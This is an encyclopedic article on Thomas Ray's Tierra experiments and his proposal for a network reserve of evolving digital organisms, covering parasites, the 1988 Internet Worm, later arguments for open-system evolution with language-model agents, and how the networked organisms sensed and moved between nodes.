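# Proposals to release evolving digital organisms onto computer networks

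## Digital organisms and the first Tierra experiment

A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors, so that a population of copies evolves by natural selection. In March 1995 the ecologist Thomas Ray proposed letting such programs evolve on the internet, using spare processor time from thousands of other people's computers (Ray, 1995, *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*). Each owner would run Ray's software in the background at low priority, the installations would pass organisms to one another, and nobody would direct the evolution.

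Ray called this space a reserve, and he meant the word fairly literally. *A Proposal to Create Two Biodiversity Reserves* presented it alongside a plan to save rainforest in northern Costa Rica, which would protect existing life while the network made room for new kinds. Ray hoped to set off a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new many-celled life forms that he dated to about 600 million years ago. He thought this was possible because of an experiment he had started five years earlier on a laptop.

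### What evolution needs, and what a computer supplies

Natural selection needs something that copies itself, copies that sometimes differ from the original and pass on their differences, and too few resources for every copy to survive.

A computer can supply the conditions for evolution. A program is a string of instructions held in memory, and it can copy itself because instructions can read a string in one place and write it in another. Flipping occasional bits during copying makes the copies vary, and the changes are heritable because later copies are made from the altered string. Memory and processor time are both limited. Memory is the space that organisms occupy, and processor time stands for energy because nothing in memory changes unless a processor is working, as Ray (1993) explains in *How I created life in a virtual universe*. The same string serves as genes when the processor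 copies it and as a body when the processor executes it. Ray's nearest biological comparison was the hypothetical early organism made only of self-copying RNA.

In most other evolutionary simulations of the period, the simulator copied the candidates and ranked them by a standard the programmer had chosen. Ray objected in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, the main technical paper on the experiment, that such a system can only find what its designer thought to reward. If organisms copy themselves, no one needs to score them, because whatever leaves more copies is fitter. Ray wanted open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new forms instead of settling after an early burst. His definition of life required both this and self-replication.

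### How an ecologist came to write Tierra

Ray was a graduate student at Harvard, writing a thesis on tropical vines, when he sat down one evening at the Cambridge Go Club with a player from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The man told him it was possible to write a self-replicating computer program. Ray saw at once that adding mutation would produce evolution, and asked how to do it. The man replied, "It's trivial." Ray knew nothing about computers and got no further with the idea for ten years.

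In 1988 Ray bought a cheap laptop for a semester in Costa Rica. On his return he bought a compiler and the tool he had been missing, a debugger, which displays the state of a machine's memory and processor while a program runs. The timing was awkward because he was trying to get tenure in biology at the University of Delaware and had lost interest in the work he was supposed to get it for. Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, reports that Ray's colleagues had already voted against his tenure once, and that a graduate seminar in ecology more or less laughed at his idea.

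In October 1989 he took it to researchers at Los Alamos and the Santa Fe Institute who worked on artificial life, the field that studies life by building systems that behave like it. They worried that his organisms might escape, which is a large part of why he later confined them to a virtual machine. Most of them also doubted that the experiment would work, because changing one instruction at random in an ordinary machine code program will almost certainly break it. Only one of the group, the physicist Steen Rasmussen, fully believed in the approach. He was already running experiments with a "soup" of machine instructions to see whether self-replication would arise by itself.

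Ray therefore designed a computer on which random changes were less likely to break a program. It was a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, and its programs could run only inside that software. He called it Tierra, Spanish for "Earth", and borrowed two features from molecular biology. The first was a small instruction set, roughly similar in size to the genetic code. Tierra has 32 instructions, none of which contains a number, so a random change usually turns one legal instruction into another.

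The parasites depend on the other feature, which is that a jump in Tierra specifies a pattern instead of the exact address used in ordinary machine code. Two instructions, written here as 0 and 1, serve only as marks, and a run of them forms a label. When an instruction specifies 0011, the system searches outward through memory for the nearest complementary run, 1100, and the processor continues from there. Ray took the idea from proteins, which find each other by matching surfaces rather than by coordinates.

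The organisms live in the soup, an area of memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. Each has its own virtual processor and gets a small slice of time in turn. An organism can write only in its own block of memory and in another that it reserves for a daughter, but it can read and execute code anywhere. When the soup is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts killing organisms from the top of a queue. Organisms move up the queue as they age and make errors. Copying flips a bit at random roughly once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, and bits also flip anywhere in the soup, but more rarely.

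### The night of 3 January 1990

To test the machine, Ray wrote a program that did nothing but copy itself. This program, the ancestor, was 80 instructions long, at one byte each. He expected to spend years improving it, but he never wrote another.

Ray started the run at night on a laptop in his bedroom. The ancestor executed 839 instructions to make its first copy, and after about 400,000 instructions the soup held some 375 organisms. Levy gives the laptop's speed as 12 million instructions an hour, so this took about two minutes. Then organisms of 79 instructions appeared and overtook those of 80, as one would expect from selection for speed, since a shorter program needs less processor time to copy.

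Ray did not expect a thriving population of organisms only 45 instructions long, because he believed that a program needed more than sixty to copy itself. He was wrong about that minimum, since evolution later produced a complete self-copier of 22 instructions. But the 45-instruction organisms were incomplete, because they had no copying code.

### How a parasite copies itself with another organism's code

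In its normal cycle, the ancestor finds the label at its beginning, 1111, and the label at its end, 1110, and subtracts one address from the other to get its size. It reserves a block of that size for a daughter. It then calls its copy procedure, labelled 1100, which copies the organism one instruction at a time, and finally it splits the daughter off.

If a mutation flips one bit in the third mark of the copy procedure's label, 1100 becomes 1110, the label for the end of the organism. When the mutant measures itself, it stops at this false end, gets a length of 45 instead of 80, and produces a daughter from its first 45 instructions. The daughter lacks the copy procedure, which comes after that point. Judging by the ancestor's listing, which Ray prints in full, the mutant mother has no 1100 label left either, so it must already have used a neighbour's code to make this daughter.

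The daughter reproduces like this:

1. It finds its beginning and its end, and stores its location and its size, 45, in the registers (small working stores) of its own virtual processor.
2. It reserves a block of 45 for a daughter of its own.
3. It calls the label 1100. Having no such label itself, it gets a match only if a complete organism lies within the search limit, which Ray generally set at 200 to 400 instructions.
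4. The parasite's processor now runs the neighbour's copy procedure. That procedure copies whatever location and size it finds in the registers, and the registers are the parasite's, so it copies the parasite.
5. The procedure ends with a "return" instruction, which sends the processor back to the parasite's own code. The parasite splits off its daughter and starts again.

The host loses nothing directly, since its processor keeps working and its code remains. Ray acknowledges in his paper that "parasite" is a slightly strong word, because the parasite harms its host only by competing for space and time, where its shorter program gives it an advantage.

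That advantage shrinks as parasites crowd out the hosts, because most parasites end up too far from any copy procedure. Their calls fail, and each failure counts as an error that moves them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recover, and the parasites after them. When Ray switched mutation off and grew the two together, their populations rose and fell in cycles like those of predators and prey. In another trial he started with twenty sizes of host. After 30 million instructions, eight sizes remained, but when he added a single type of parasite, sixteen remained, including the parasite. Ecologists have seen the same effect from predators that hold down the strongest competitor. This result seems to be the best evidence that Tierra was useful for ecology, because it comes from a controlled comparison rather than a resemblance that a naturalist happened to notice.

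### Resistant hosts and cheaters

Some of the 79-instruction organisms resisted parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out, whereas it coexisted indefinitely with the ancestor. Later, a 51-instruction parasite overcame the resistance. It differed from the 45-instruction parasite by a single event, in which seven instructions "of unknown origin" had replaced one. Ray tested fourteen other organisms of that length, and none could overcome the resistance.

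His paper reports these trials without explaining how the resistance worked. According to Levy, the resistant host stopped keeping its location and size in the registers after each copy, so a parasite that ran the host's code was left without its own location and size and could not copy itself again. The drawback was that the host had to measure itself before every copy.

Some organisms evolved a harsher defence against parasites, and Ray called them hyper-parasites. One that he analysed was 80 instructions long, like the ancestor, but differed from it in 19 of them. When a parasite's processor runs the hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure jumps back into the hyper-parasite's own cycle instead of returning to the parasite. The code there overwrites the processor's registers with the hyper-parasite's location and size, so from then on the processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.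 The ordinary parasites went extinct.

The survivors were close relatives, and some of them evolved into a 61-instruction form that could reproduce only beside another of its kind, because one of its jumps landed in the tail of the neighbouring organism and execution continued from there into its own beginning. A 27-instruction organism then appeared between two such neighbours. The jump landed in this organism instead, and it loaded its own location and size into the processor. Ray called these organisms cheaters, and his 1993 essay uses trust and betrayal as a vivid metaphor for the misdirected jump.

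That essay also seems to compress into one night a sequence that must have taken days. In the technical paper, the arms race spans a billion instructions, which would take more than three days at the laptop's speed. Parasites could have appeared on the first evening, since they typically emerge within a few million instructions. Levy adds that parasites and the arms race that followed them recurred in later runs.

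It is unclear whether evolution in Tierra was open-ended. Ray said in his paper that it was, and he could point to more than 29,000 self-copying genotypes. In one long run, an organism evolved that copied three instructions per pass of its copying loop instead of the ancestor's one, a technique programmers call loop unrolling. But the paper also reports that in runs favouring small size, evolution shrank the organisms to between 22 and 30 instructions and then stalled. By 1995 Ray was writing that nothing more complex could beat a short, fast copier on a single machine, and this was his main reason for wanting a network.

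### The Internet Worm of 1988

In the early 1990s, self-copying programs on a network would have reminded people of the Internet Worm. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that runs independently and can spread a fully working version of itself to other machines, whereas a virus attaches itself to another program and needs that program to run. Not all worms were hostile; around 1980, researchers at Xerox PARC had built some to do useful work on their own network.

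On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began breaking into Unix computers by exploiting flaws in standard software and guessing passwords. It reinfected the same machines until some could do nothing but run copies of it. According to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), it infected up to 6,000 computers within hours, on a network of about 60,000. Experts cleared most sites in two days and found no permanent damage, though GAO judged that a few changes to the program could have caused a great deal. Spafford recalls that many people feared the worm was quietly altering files while they looked for a cure.

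Robert Tappan Morris, the Cornell graduate student who wrote the Morris worm, apparently meant no harm. According to an FBI retrospective cited in *37 years ago this week, the Morris worm infected 10%* (Tom's Hardware), he wanted to gauge the size of the internet. A court convicted him anyway, and *Do you know what the Morris worm is* (Purdue cyberTAP) gives the sentence as probation, a fine and 400 hours of community service.

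### Three kinds of release

Ray's proposal and Morris's worm both involve self-copying code on a network but have little else in common. "Releasing" digital organisms can mean at least three things.

In Ray's reserve, organisms move among nodes, which are computers whose owners have agreed to take part, and always stay inside a virtual machine. Ray stresses in *Network Tierra FAQ* that the Tierra software does not copy itself or travel. An owner has to download and install it, and organisms cannot reach a computer that isn't running it. Owners can stop receiving organisms by stopping the program.

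Native code runs directly on a real processor, with no virtual machine in between. A native program that spreads by itself can run on any suitable computer it gets into, whether or not the owner agreed. The Internet Worm did this but did not evolve. Ray's paper identifies self-spreading native code that evolves as the danger to avoid, since a mutating worm would be hard to eradicate because any description of it would soon be out of date.

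The organism in an artificial-life experiment can also be an agent that acts on public services. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose actions and carries them out with tools such as a web account or a wallet. It may never leave its maker's server, yet it can post, trade and talk to strangers. Those strangers can't uninstall it, because it isn't on their machines, but they can block its account or complain to whoever runs the service.

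## Why researchers wanted a network instead of one machine

On a single machine, evolution favored shorter organisms in Ray's system. Ray (1994) reports in *Digital Evolution as a Complex System* that a 22-instruction descendant evolved overnight and needed only 146 processor cycles to copy itself, so it could make more than five copies while the ancestor made one. An organism with an extra ability also had to copy the code for it, and the environment offered little that such an ability could exploit.

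More complex programs did evolve when complexity made copying faster. In one experiment, Ray added instructions for starting extra processes and wrote an ancestor that split the copying between two of them. Its descendants evolved to use sixteen, the most the system allowed, and needed a more complex program to coordinate them. But all sixteen processes did the same job on different stretches of the genome. Ray wanted programs whose parts did different jobs, as the cells of an animal do, and he didn't think a single machine created any selection pressure for them.

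### What Ray expected from the internet

In his 1995 proposal, Ray argued from ecology that complexity evolves in communities of interacting species and that such communities need large spaces. He thought the best space would consist of partly isolated habitats that differ from one another and sometimes change. Partial isolation helps because a type of organism that would die out in one habitat can survive in another.

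The internet was the cheapest way to get the space the organisms needed. According to Slack's *Virtual Evolution*, Ray estimated that a single machine with enough complexity would cost 300 million dollars, whereas volunteers would donate their idle processor time for free.

A network would also give the organisms a more varied environment. Tierra would use only the processor time that a computer's owner left over, so the organisms' energy supply would rise when the owner slept and fall when the owner worked. Even an organism that copied itself quickly would run short of energy if it stayed on a busy node. Ray imagined organisms migrating around the planet each day to stay where it was night. Because owners keep irregular hours, however, he expected selection to favour organisms that could sense conditions on other nodes and choose where to go.

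An organism's best choice of node would depend on what other organisms did. If they all moved to the node with the most free processor time, they wouldn't all fit, and those that did would each get little of that time. Ray therefore expected social behaviour to evolve, including flocking and its opposite. He thought organisms would then adapt mainly to each other rather than to the network.

His example was the rainforest that grows on white sand in the tropics. Its physical environment is sand, air, rain and sunlight, yet by his count it holds hundreds of thousands of species. They can't all be adapted just to the sand, and most are adapted to other living things, which make up nearly all of each species' environment.

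The example shows that a simple setting can support a complex community, but it raises a problem for the rest of the argument. If organisms can supply each other's complexity on bare sand, it is unclear why they couldn't do so in a single soup, where parasites and hosts were already adapting to each other. Ray answered that varied conditions would start the process and interactions would then sustain it. In a later paper, *Evolution of Complexity*, he wrote more firmly that simply scaling up Tierra would "certainly not" escape stasis, and he counted the network's uneven conditions as a separate benefit from its size.

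### The Cambrian analogy

According to Ray's dates, life began about 3.5 billion years ago and stayed single-celled for almost 3 billion years. Large animals with nervous systems then appeared abruptly. Ray suggested that complexity might have risen by eight orders of magnitude in three million years, though he didn't explain how he got the figure.

The increase came in a burst, which was important to him. If complexity had built up steadily, he wrote, using evolution to generate it would probably be hopeless, since nobody can run a program for a billion years. But if it comes quickly once conditions are right, an experimenter who supplies those conditions might see results in a reasonable time.

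Ray also thought computers were a better medium for evolution than chemistry. He asked readers to imagine a society of silicon robots that had never heard of carbon-based life. A robot arrives with a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and a few minerals, and asks whether anyone could build a computer from them. The robot engineers see no point, because silicon is much better suited. Evolution had made brains from the same ingredients, so Ray expected it to get further, and faster, in a medium designed for processing information.

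Ray made the argument conditional on the Cambrian explosion being a general property of evolving systems, but Earth's history is the only case to generalise from. Standish points out in *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* that this case is also biased, because observers will always find rising complexity in their own past, however rare such histories are. If they are rare, the 3 billion years before the explosion may be a better guide to digital evolution than the explosion itself. Ray later became more cautious. In *Evolution of Complexity*, he compared evolution to an artist who might be magnificent in oil paint but incapable of sculpting stone, and said there was no evidence yet of how well evolution would work in the digital medium.

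### Harvesting software from the reserve

According to *Revolution in A-Life Evolution* (Slack, 1994), Ray wanted to learn how evolution produces great increases in complexity, and he also had a commercial motive, to create new software. His employer from 1993, a Kyoto research laboratory with telecommunications industry funding, was paying for the work partly because some of the organisms might be marketable.

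The proposal describes the route from the reserve to the customer:

1. Digital naturalists observe the organisms in the reserve and publish what they find.
2. When one of them notices a useful behaviour, they capture some of the organisms and take them to a laboratory.
3. Breeders strengthen the useful behaviour and reduce "unruly wild behavior", if necessary by inserting code written by hand or taken from other organisms.
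4. They neuter the result so that it can't multiply on a customer's machine, where it would also be free of the reserve's mutations.
5. A company sells it. The wild organisms stay in the public domain, and the profit goes to whoever did the domesticating.

Ray added that developers might translate the neutered program into native code to make it faster. Evolved code would then run outside the virtual machine, but only after losing its ability to reproduce.

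The reserve's most likely product was a program that could find its way around networks, because the reserve would select for that ability. Voice recognition was much less likely, since the organisms would never encounter a voice. He also didn't expect accounting software, or anything else that had to be exactly right. The programs would be more like a guard dog, whose neural circuitry nobody can check but whose owner can see whether it barks at strangers.

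Ray (1996), in *Digital Evolution*, described the aim as "setting evolution free". He didn't propose breeding for useful software from the start because, he argued, breeders can only vary what already exists. They turned poor wild corn into high-yield corn, but nobody could have bred algae into corn. A breeder who knew only algae couldn't have imagined corn, and even with a full description of it wouldn't have known which intermediate forms to favour. Ray hoped for software that was just as hard to foresee. He also said that intervening would probably inhibit diversification.

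The point about imagination is hard to dispute, but the claim that steering does harm is weaker. Ray supported it with thought experiments, and a later experiment suggests otherwise. Researchers working with Avida, a platform inspired by Tierra, gave extra processor time to organisms that carried out arithmetical operations. Standish reports that the organisms became more complex, though in the way the researchers had chosen to reward.

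### The later argument: closed systems stall

Thirty years after Ray's proposal, *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) gave a different reason for putting digital organisms on the internet. Tierra and Avida both produced an early burst of novelty and then levelled off. Hu and Rong attribute this to the systems being closed. Their rules and environments were fixed, so once the organisms had adapted to these and to each other, nothing new was left to evolve. Earth's biosphere, which has kept producing new forms, exchanges energy with space by taking in sunlight and radiating heat. Hu and Rong conclude that open-ended evolution may need a system that continually exchanges energy or information with the world outside it.

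Hu and Rong ask for much more than Ray did. The outside world would have affected Ray's organisms mainly through the amount of processor time available on each node. Hu and Rong want markets and strangers to act on the organisms directly, as happened in Spore.fun, the experiment with language-model agents that they studied. They acknowledge that its five generations did not show open-ended evolution.

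The researchers' account of why Tierra stalled relies on a quotation from Standish, that such systems "rapidly adapt to and exhaust the possibilities of a fairly simple environment". Standish was reporting the common explanation, which he introduced with "It is thought that", and his own experiment tested something else.

Standish ran Tierra for 6 billion instructions and gave each organism processor time in proportion to its length, which removed the penalty for being long. He then estimated complexity partly by counting the positions in each program where a mutation would change how the organism behaved towards others. The organisms grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but their complexity did not increase. The ancestor had 62 such positions, while an organism of 397 instructions that appeared more than halfway through the run had 28. Standish notes that this was a single run and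 not a very long one. Still, the result suggests that Ray was right to want more than an end to the pressure for shortness, because the organisms also needed conditions that favoured complexity.

The other work that Hu and Rong draw on gives less support to openness than their summary implies. They cite the computer scientists David Ackley and Trent Small for the view that outside shocks are essential to "indefinite scalability". Channon quotes Ackley and Small's definition of the term in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*: "supporting open-ended computational growth without requiring substantial re-engineering". This definition covers how large a machine can get, but not who can access it. In *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, Ackley (2016) even denies that the internet as people commonly use it would qualify as indefinitely scalable, because its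 supply of addresses is finite.

Hu and Rong also cite *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a collection of research on the subject. Packard and colleagues conclude that artificial systems are still far less open-ended than biology and that nobody understands the mechanisms well enough to engineer open-endedness. They don't attribute the gap to a lack of openness to the outside.

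### How to tell whether evolution has stalled

Researchers disagree about what should count as open-ended, partly because some novelties are much bigger than others. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, uses simulated creatures to distinguish three sizes of novelty. A limb of a new length is an exploratory novelty, and a system could keep producing new lengths forever without producing a wing. Legs are an expansive novelty if all earlier creatures moved like snakes, and flight is a transformational novelty if all earlier creatures stayed on the ground.

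The best-known test measures how long components last. Mark Bedau, Emile Snyder and Norman Packard devised it in the 1990s and called its measures evolutionary activity statistics. The experimenter picks a type of component, such as a gene or a genotype, and records at regular intervals which ones are present. A component's activity is the time it has existed so far, not counting any periods of absence. The idea is that useless components tend to disappear, so persistence is a sign of usefulness.

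Some useless components survive by luck. To account for this, the experimenter runs a "shadow" copy of the system in which selection is random. Components count as adaptive only if they outlast those in the shadow copy.

Take an invented run with four snapshots, in which C is a mutant of A and B leaves no descendants:

| Genotype | Present at snapshots | Activity at snapshot 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
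| B | 1, 2 | extinct, not counted |
| C | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

Total activity at snapshot 4 is 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Suppose nothing in the shadow run lasts more than two snapshots. A passed that threshold at snapshot 3, and C has just passed it. D may be a short-lived accident. New activity is the activity of the components that have just passed the threshold, divided by the number of components present, so here it is 3/3 = 1.

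Suppose that A and C survive indefinitely and no later mutant lasts more than two snapshots. Total activity keeps rising, by an average of about two per snapshot over the long run, but new activity falls to zero, so the test correctly classifies the system as stalled. A soup that keeps producing mutants also fails if none of them lasts. To pass, a system needs newcomers that keep crossing the threshold and total activity that grows without limit.

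Bedau and colleagues applied the test to families in the fossil record, and Earth's biosphere passed. They used no shadow because they reasoned that a family would rarely leave fossils unless it was reasonably well adapted. For artificial systems, Channon improved the test by resetting the shadow to match the real population after every snapshot. Without these resets, the two populations diverge at random, and comparing them becomes less and less meaningful.

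Another set of measures, MODES, starts by discarding lineages that soon die out. If the filter in the invented run is survival for two snapshots, then at snapshot 4 it keeps A and C from snapshot 2. One snapshot earlier, it would have kept only A. The change score is therefore 1 because C has joined the survivors, and the novelty score is also 1 because C had never been among them before. If C vanished and later returned, it would add to the change score again but not to the novelty score. The other two scores measure the survivors' complexity and ecological diversity.

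Both methods need someone to decide in advance what to count. Packard and colleagues see this as a basic problem, because the most interesting novelty would be a kind of thing nobody had thought to list. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) adds that some MODES measures only make sense in Avida. Hu and Rong say their agents' lineages show spikes in evolutionary activity and persist past the MODES filter, but they don't report calculating either.

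### Does the thermodynamic analogy apply to software?

The second law of thermodynamics says that entropy, roughly disorder, cannot decrease in an isolated system. Living things stay organised because they take in useful energy and give off heat. Hu and Rong reason that a closed digital world must run down in a similar way.

A computer running Tierra is not isolated, though, because it draws electricity and gives off heat. The analogy also fails inside the simulation, where processor time stands in for energy. The organisms received a steady supply of processor time from outside, and evolution still stalled.

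Taylor (2015), in *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, observes that digital organisms aren't subject to entropy and decay unless the designer builds these into their world. He thinks it might be worth doing so, because organisms would then have to maintain themselves, but he treats the importance of entropy for open-ended evolution as unsettled. Packard and colleagues likewise ask whether open-ended evolution can be related to thermodynamics at all.

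Hu and Rong cite one of Ray's papers when they make the entropy argument, but Ray denied that the laws of thermodynamics governed his organisms. The "entropy" he measured in Tierra was the genetic diversity of the soup, calculated as −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of the soup that each genotype occupies. It rose quickly to a stable level and fell sharply when a successful new type drove others extinct. High entropy in this sense means a varied population, which is close to the opposite of a system running down.

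One argument for a network is that a closed program with fixed rules and finite memory has a limited number of possible states, so it must eventually run out of new ones. But a soup of 60,000 instructions, each one of 32 kinds, has 32^60,000 possible arrangements, a number with about 90,000 digits, and Tierra stalled after exploring almost none of them. Taylor's 2018 paper distinguishes systems that are open-ended in theory from those that are open-ended in effect because their possibilities would outlast any actual run. A closed system could be open-ended only in the second sense.

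### What closed systems have achieved

The strongest counterexample to the closed-system argument is Geb, a simulated two-dimensional world that Channon built. Evolved neural networks control its agents, and selection comes from the agents' encounters with each other rather than a score set by a designer. Channon reports that the agents evolved following, fighting, fleeing and mimicry. Geb was the first artificial system to pass the activity test, and the only one to have passed Channon's stricter version when he published the paper.

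Channon then asked whether the most complex individual would keep getting more complex in a larger Geb. He measured complexity as the number of different genes involved in building an agent's neural network, and ran Geb twenty times at each combination of four world sizes and four limits on the number of neurons. Raising only the world size or only the neuron limit soon stopped increasing complexity, but when he raised both together, complexity kept increasing as far as he could test.

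However, it increased only logarithmically. Each doubling of both limits added about the same amount, so ten such increases would require a world about a thousand times as wide and a neuron limit about a thousand times as high. If Tierra behaved in the same way, thousands of donated computers would have given Ray only a few such increases, which supports his later view that size alone was not enough. Channon also acknowledges that Geb's agents are hard to interpret, so the evidence for continuing novelty is mostly statistical rather than observable in their behaviour.

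Hiroki Sayama, who builds biologically inspired models, has taken a different approach, using an artificial chemistry in which groups of elements can be fitter than the elements alone. Larger groups have far more possible forms, and in an interview, *The Art of Making Things Evolve*, he argues that adaptation can increase complexity when the space of designs is large enough. This growth happens without contact with the outside world.

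None of these systems comes near the biosphere in complexity, so they don't refute the closed-system argument as a claim about great complexity. But comparing Tierra with Earth can't establish that claim either, because the two differ in size, age and chemistry as well as in openness.

### A rich environment or the public internet?

Taylor's 2015 paper lists what he thinks open-ended evolution requires. Individuals must reproduce reliably and be able to have offspring more complex than themselves. The medium must allow a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions. Mutations must often lead from one workable organism to another, and something, such as coevolution or migration, must keep driving change. Nothing on the list requires contact with people or markets outside the experiment.

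Moving Tierra to the internet would also have left some of the likely obstacles in place. Taylor notes that barring organisms from overwriting each other's code protected them well enough for evolution to continue, but limited what they could do to each other. The virtual processor that interpreted their instructions also could not evolve. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* lists a small, uniform environment and the system's fixed "biochemistry" among the common explanations for the stall, and a network helps only with the environment.

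A private cluster could supply most of the features Ray wanted from the internet. Its operators could divide it into habitats, restrict movement between them, and vary the available processor time, either on a schedule or by replaying a record of when real people used their computers. Ray had already helped to simulate a small version of the network on a parallel machine. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) also seeks scale in commercially available distributed hardware. In 1995 the public internet was attractive largely because it had many computers that were free to use.

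Hu and Rong's argument depends on strangers who respond to what the organisms do, which a cluster can't supply. Testing it would take at least three versions of the same experiment: one connected to the live internet, one fed a recording of the same traffic, and one sealed but with an equally varied artificial environment. If only the live version kept producing new adaptations, outsiders' responses would explain the difference. If the version fed the recording produced just as many, researchers could get the same benefit without exposing anyone to the organisms.

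## How Network Tierra's organisms sensed, moved and reproduced

Ray's argument for a network depended on organisms that could compare nodes and move between them. The 80-instruction ancestor could do neither, so Ray needed new instructions, a way to give organisms information about other nodes, and an ancestor that used both.

Agnès Charrel, a student from France's Institut National des Télécommunications, helped write the first networked version of Tierra at Ray's laboratory between August 1994 and January 1995. In *Tierra Network Version*, Charrel (1995) reasoned that organisms able to migrate would need "feelers", because they could otherwise only pick a destination at random. Ray wrote the first ancestor with these abilities in April 1996 and kept revising it. By January 1997 it had ten cells, two for reproduction and eight for sensing. In *Network Tierra*, Ray (1998) pictured the nodes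 as an archipelago and hoped the ancestor's descendants would evolve ways to forage across the islands for processor time.

### Why a thread counts as a cell

A thread is one path of execution through a program, and a program can run several at once. In Tierra, each thread had its own virtual processor, which Ray called a cell.

In *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, Thearling and Ray (1994) based their comparison between digital and many-celled organisms on three features of many-celled life: the organism starts as one cell that divides, all its cells carry the same genes, and different cells can use different genes. An animal needs a copy of the genome in every cell because genes can't easily cross cell membranes. Tierra's processors all read the same memory, so extra copies would only waste space and copying time. Thearling and Ray therefore let all of an organism's processors run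 a single shared program.

Cells divide using an instruction called *split*, which creates a second processor at the same point in the program. The instruction shifts the original processor's number one binary place to the left and gives the new processor that number plus 1. A processor numbered 0 becomes two, numbered 0 and 1, and a second split gives four, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11. The program can use these numbers to give each processor a different stretch of the genome to copy, or to send processors to different parts of the code.

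Processors differentiate, in Ray's sense, only when they are sent to different code. Two processors that copy different halves of a genome run the same instructions, so they belong to one cell type. *Digital-Organic Analogies* (Ray, 1998) defines a tissue as a collection of cells of the same type. Ray later acknowledged that the code two threads execute may differ only trivially, so someone still has to work out what each thread does.

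An animal's cells share the food it eats, but Tierra gave each of an organism's processors a full slice of time whenever the organism's turn came. An organism with ten processors could therefore execute ten times as many instructions per turn as an organism with one. An organism lost little by adding cells until it reached the system's limit on processors. At the limit, each sensory cell took a place that a copying cell could have had.

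Thearling and Ray ran the experiment in which organisms went from two processors to sixteen, though their first attempt failed. The descendants of their first two-processor ancestor improved in other ways but never gained a third processor. Dividing the work was hard because the instruction set had no direct way to calculate with a processor's number. Thearling and Ray added four instructions for this and wrote a new ancestor, 82 instructions long. About 215 million clock cycles into one run, organisms with four processors took over. They were 52 instructions long, compared with 44 for their two-processor rivals, but reproduced in 30% less time.

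Fifteen of those 52 instructions were padding that did nothing. They were there because the four processors shared the copying equally, so the length had to be a multiple of four. Evolution then removed some of the padding, four instructions at a time, until the organisms were 40 instructions long. For the network, Ray wrote an ancestor whose cells were differentiated from the start, rather than waiting for a second cell type to evolve.

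### From one cell to a daughter on another machine

The January 1997 ancestor starts as one cell with 320 bytes of code, four times as much as the original ancestor had. *The Network Ancestor* (Ray, 1998) divides this code into six genes, for self-examination, differentiation, reproduction, copying, development and sensing. Another 27 bytes at the end do nothing.

The first cell measures itself as the original ancestor did. It then splits, and each resulting cell checks its number. Cell 0 jumps to the reproduction gene and cell 1 to the sensing gene. Both then use the copying and development genes, which any cell can call as procedures.

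The reproductive cell next reserves memory for a daughter, which needs 320 bytes for its code and 512 for sensory data, or 832 in total. The program multiplies the code size by three and reserves 960 bytes, leaving 128 unused. The cell then splits in two, and each half copies 160 bytes of the code. Neither copies the sensory data, so the daughter inherits none of the information its mother's sensory cells have collected about the network.

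Copying finishes 1,030 instructions after the program starts, counting instructions that the cells execute in parallel as one. One of the two reproductive cells then halts. The other reads a network address that the sensory tissue has left near the start of the mother's data area, and executes an instruction called *divide*. Tierra sends the daughter to the node at that address and erases her code from the mother's node. If the address is the mother's own, the daughter stays there.

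The reproductive cell then reserves another 960 bytes and starts again. It continues until the reaper kills the mother or a periodic event kills every organism on the node.

The mother never moves. Charrel had proposed treating the birth of a daughter on another node as migration because the daughter is genetically similar to her mother. Tierra also had an instruction, *surf*, that let an organism move itself, but the ancestor could spread without it.

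Many daughters could be lost on the way. The networked version sent its messages by UDP, an internet protocol that doesn't confirm delivery, and the mother's node kept no copy of the daughter, so the daughter died if the message was lost. Charrel explains that TCP, a more reliable protocol, would have frozen the soup while two machines set up a connection. She also thought perfect reliability was unnecessary, since real networks lose messages and Tierra was designed to be an unreliable computer.

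### What the sensory cells read

While the reproductive tissue copies the genome, the sensory tissue looks for somewhere to send the daughter. Its information comes from a mechanism called TPing, after *ping*, the Unix command that checks whether another computer is responding. Charrel's version reported a node's speed, its number of organisms and the size of its soup. The later version reported more:

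| Value | What it measures | Possible use to an organism |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Tierra instructions executed per second, over the last million | Energy supply |
| Number of organisms | Organisms living on the node | Competition for time and space |
| Soup size | Memory in bytes | Room for organisms |
| Travel time | Milliseconds for a request to get there and a reply to return | Distance |
| Clock time | Time on the node's clock | Following the night around the planet |
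| Instructions executed | Total since Tierra started, and total while online | Age of the habitat, and whether the node is often offline |
| Operating system | Type of system under Tierra | Specialising in one type, which Ray thought questionable |

The ancestor uses only the first two values to choose a node. Ray supplied the others in case evolution found a use for them.

An organism reads these values from records on its own node. Each node keeps one record for every other node it knows about, and after every million instructions it asks all those nodes for new values. Every message includes the sender's values, so each request and reply updates the records on both nodes. In the 1996 ancestor, which Ray (1997) described under the same title, the sensory cell checked the age of each record and requested new values if the record was too old. Ray gave the job of requesting values to the Tierra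 software after mutants in early tests sent far too many requests.

The records could still be out of date. A node takes 101 seconds to execute a million instructions at 9,900 per second, and 25 minutes at 664 per second. The project logged both speeds on one machine within an hour. A request from either node refreshed both nodes' records, so a record became 25 minutes old only when both nodes were slow.

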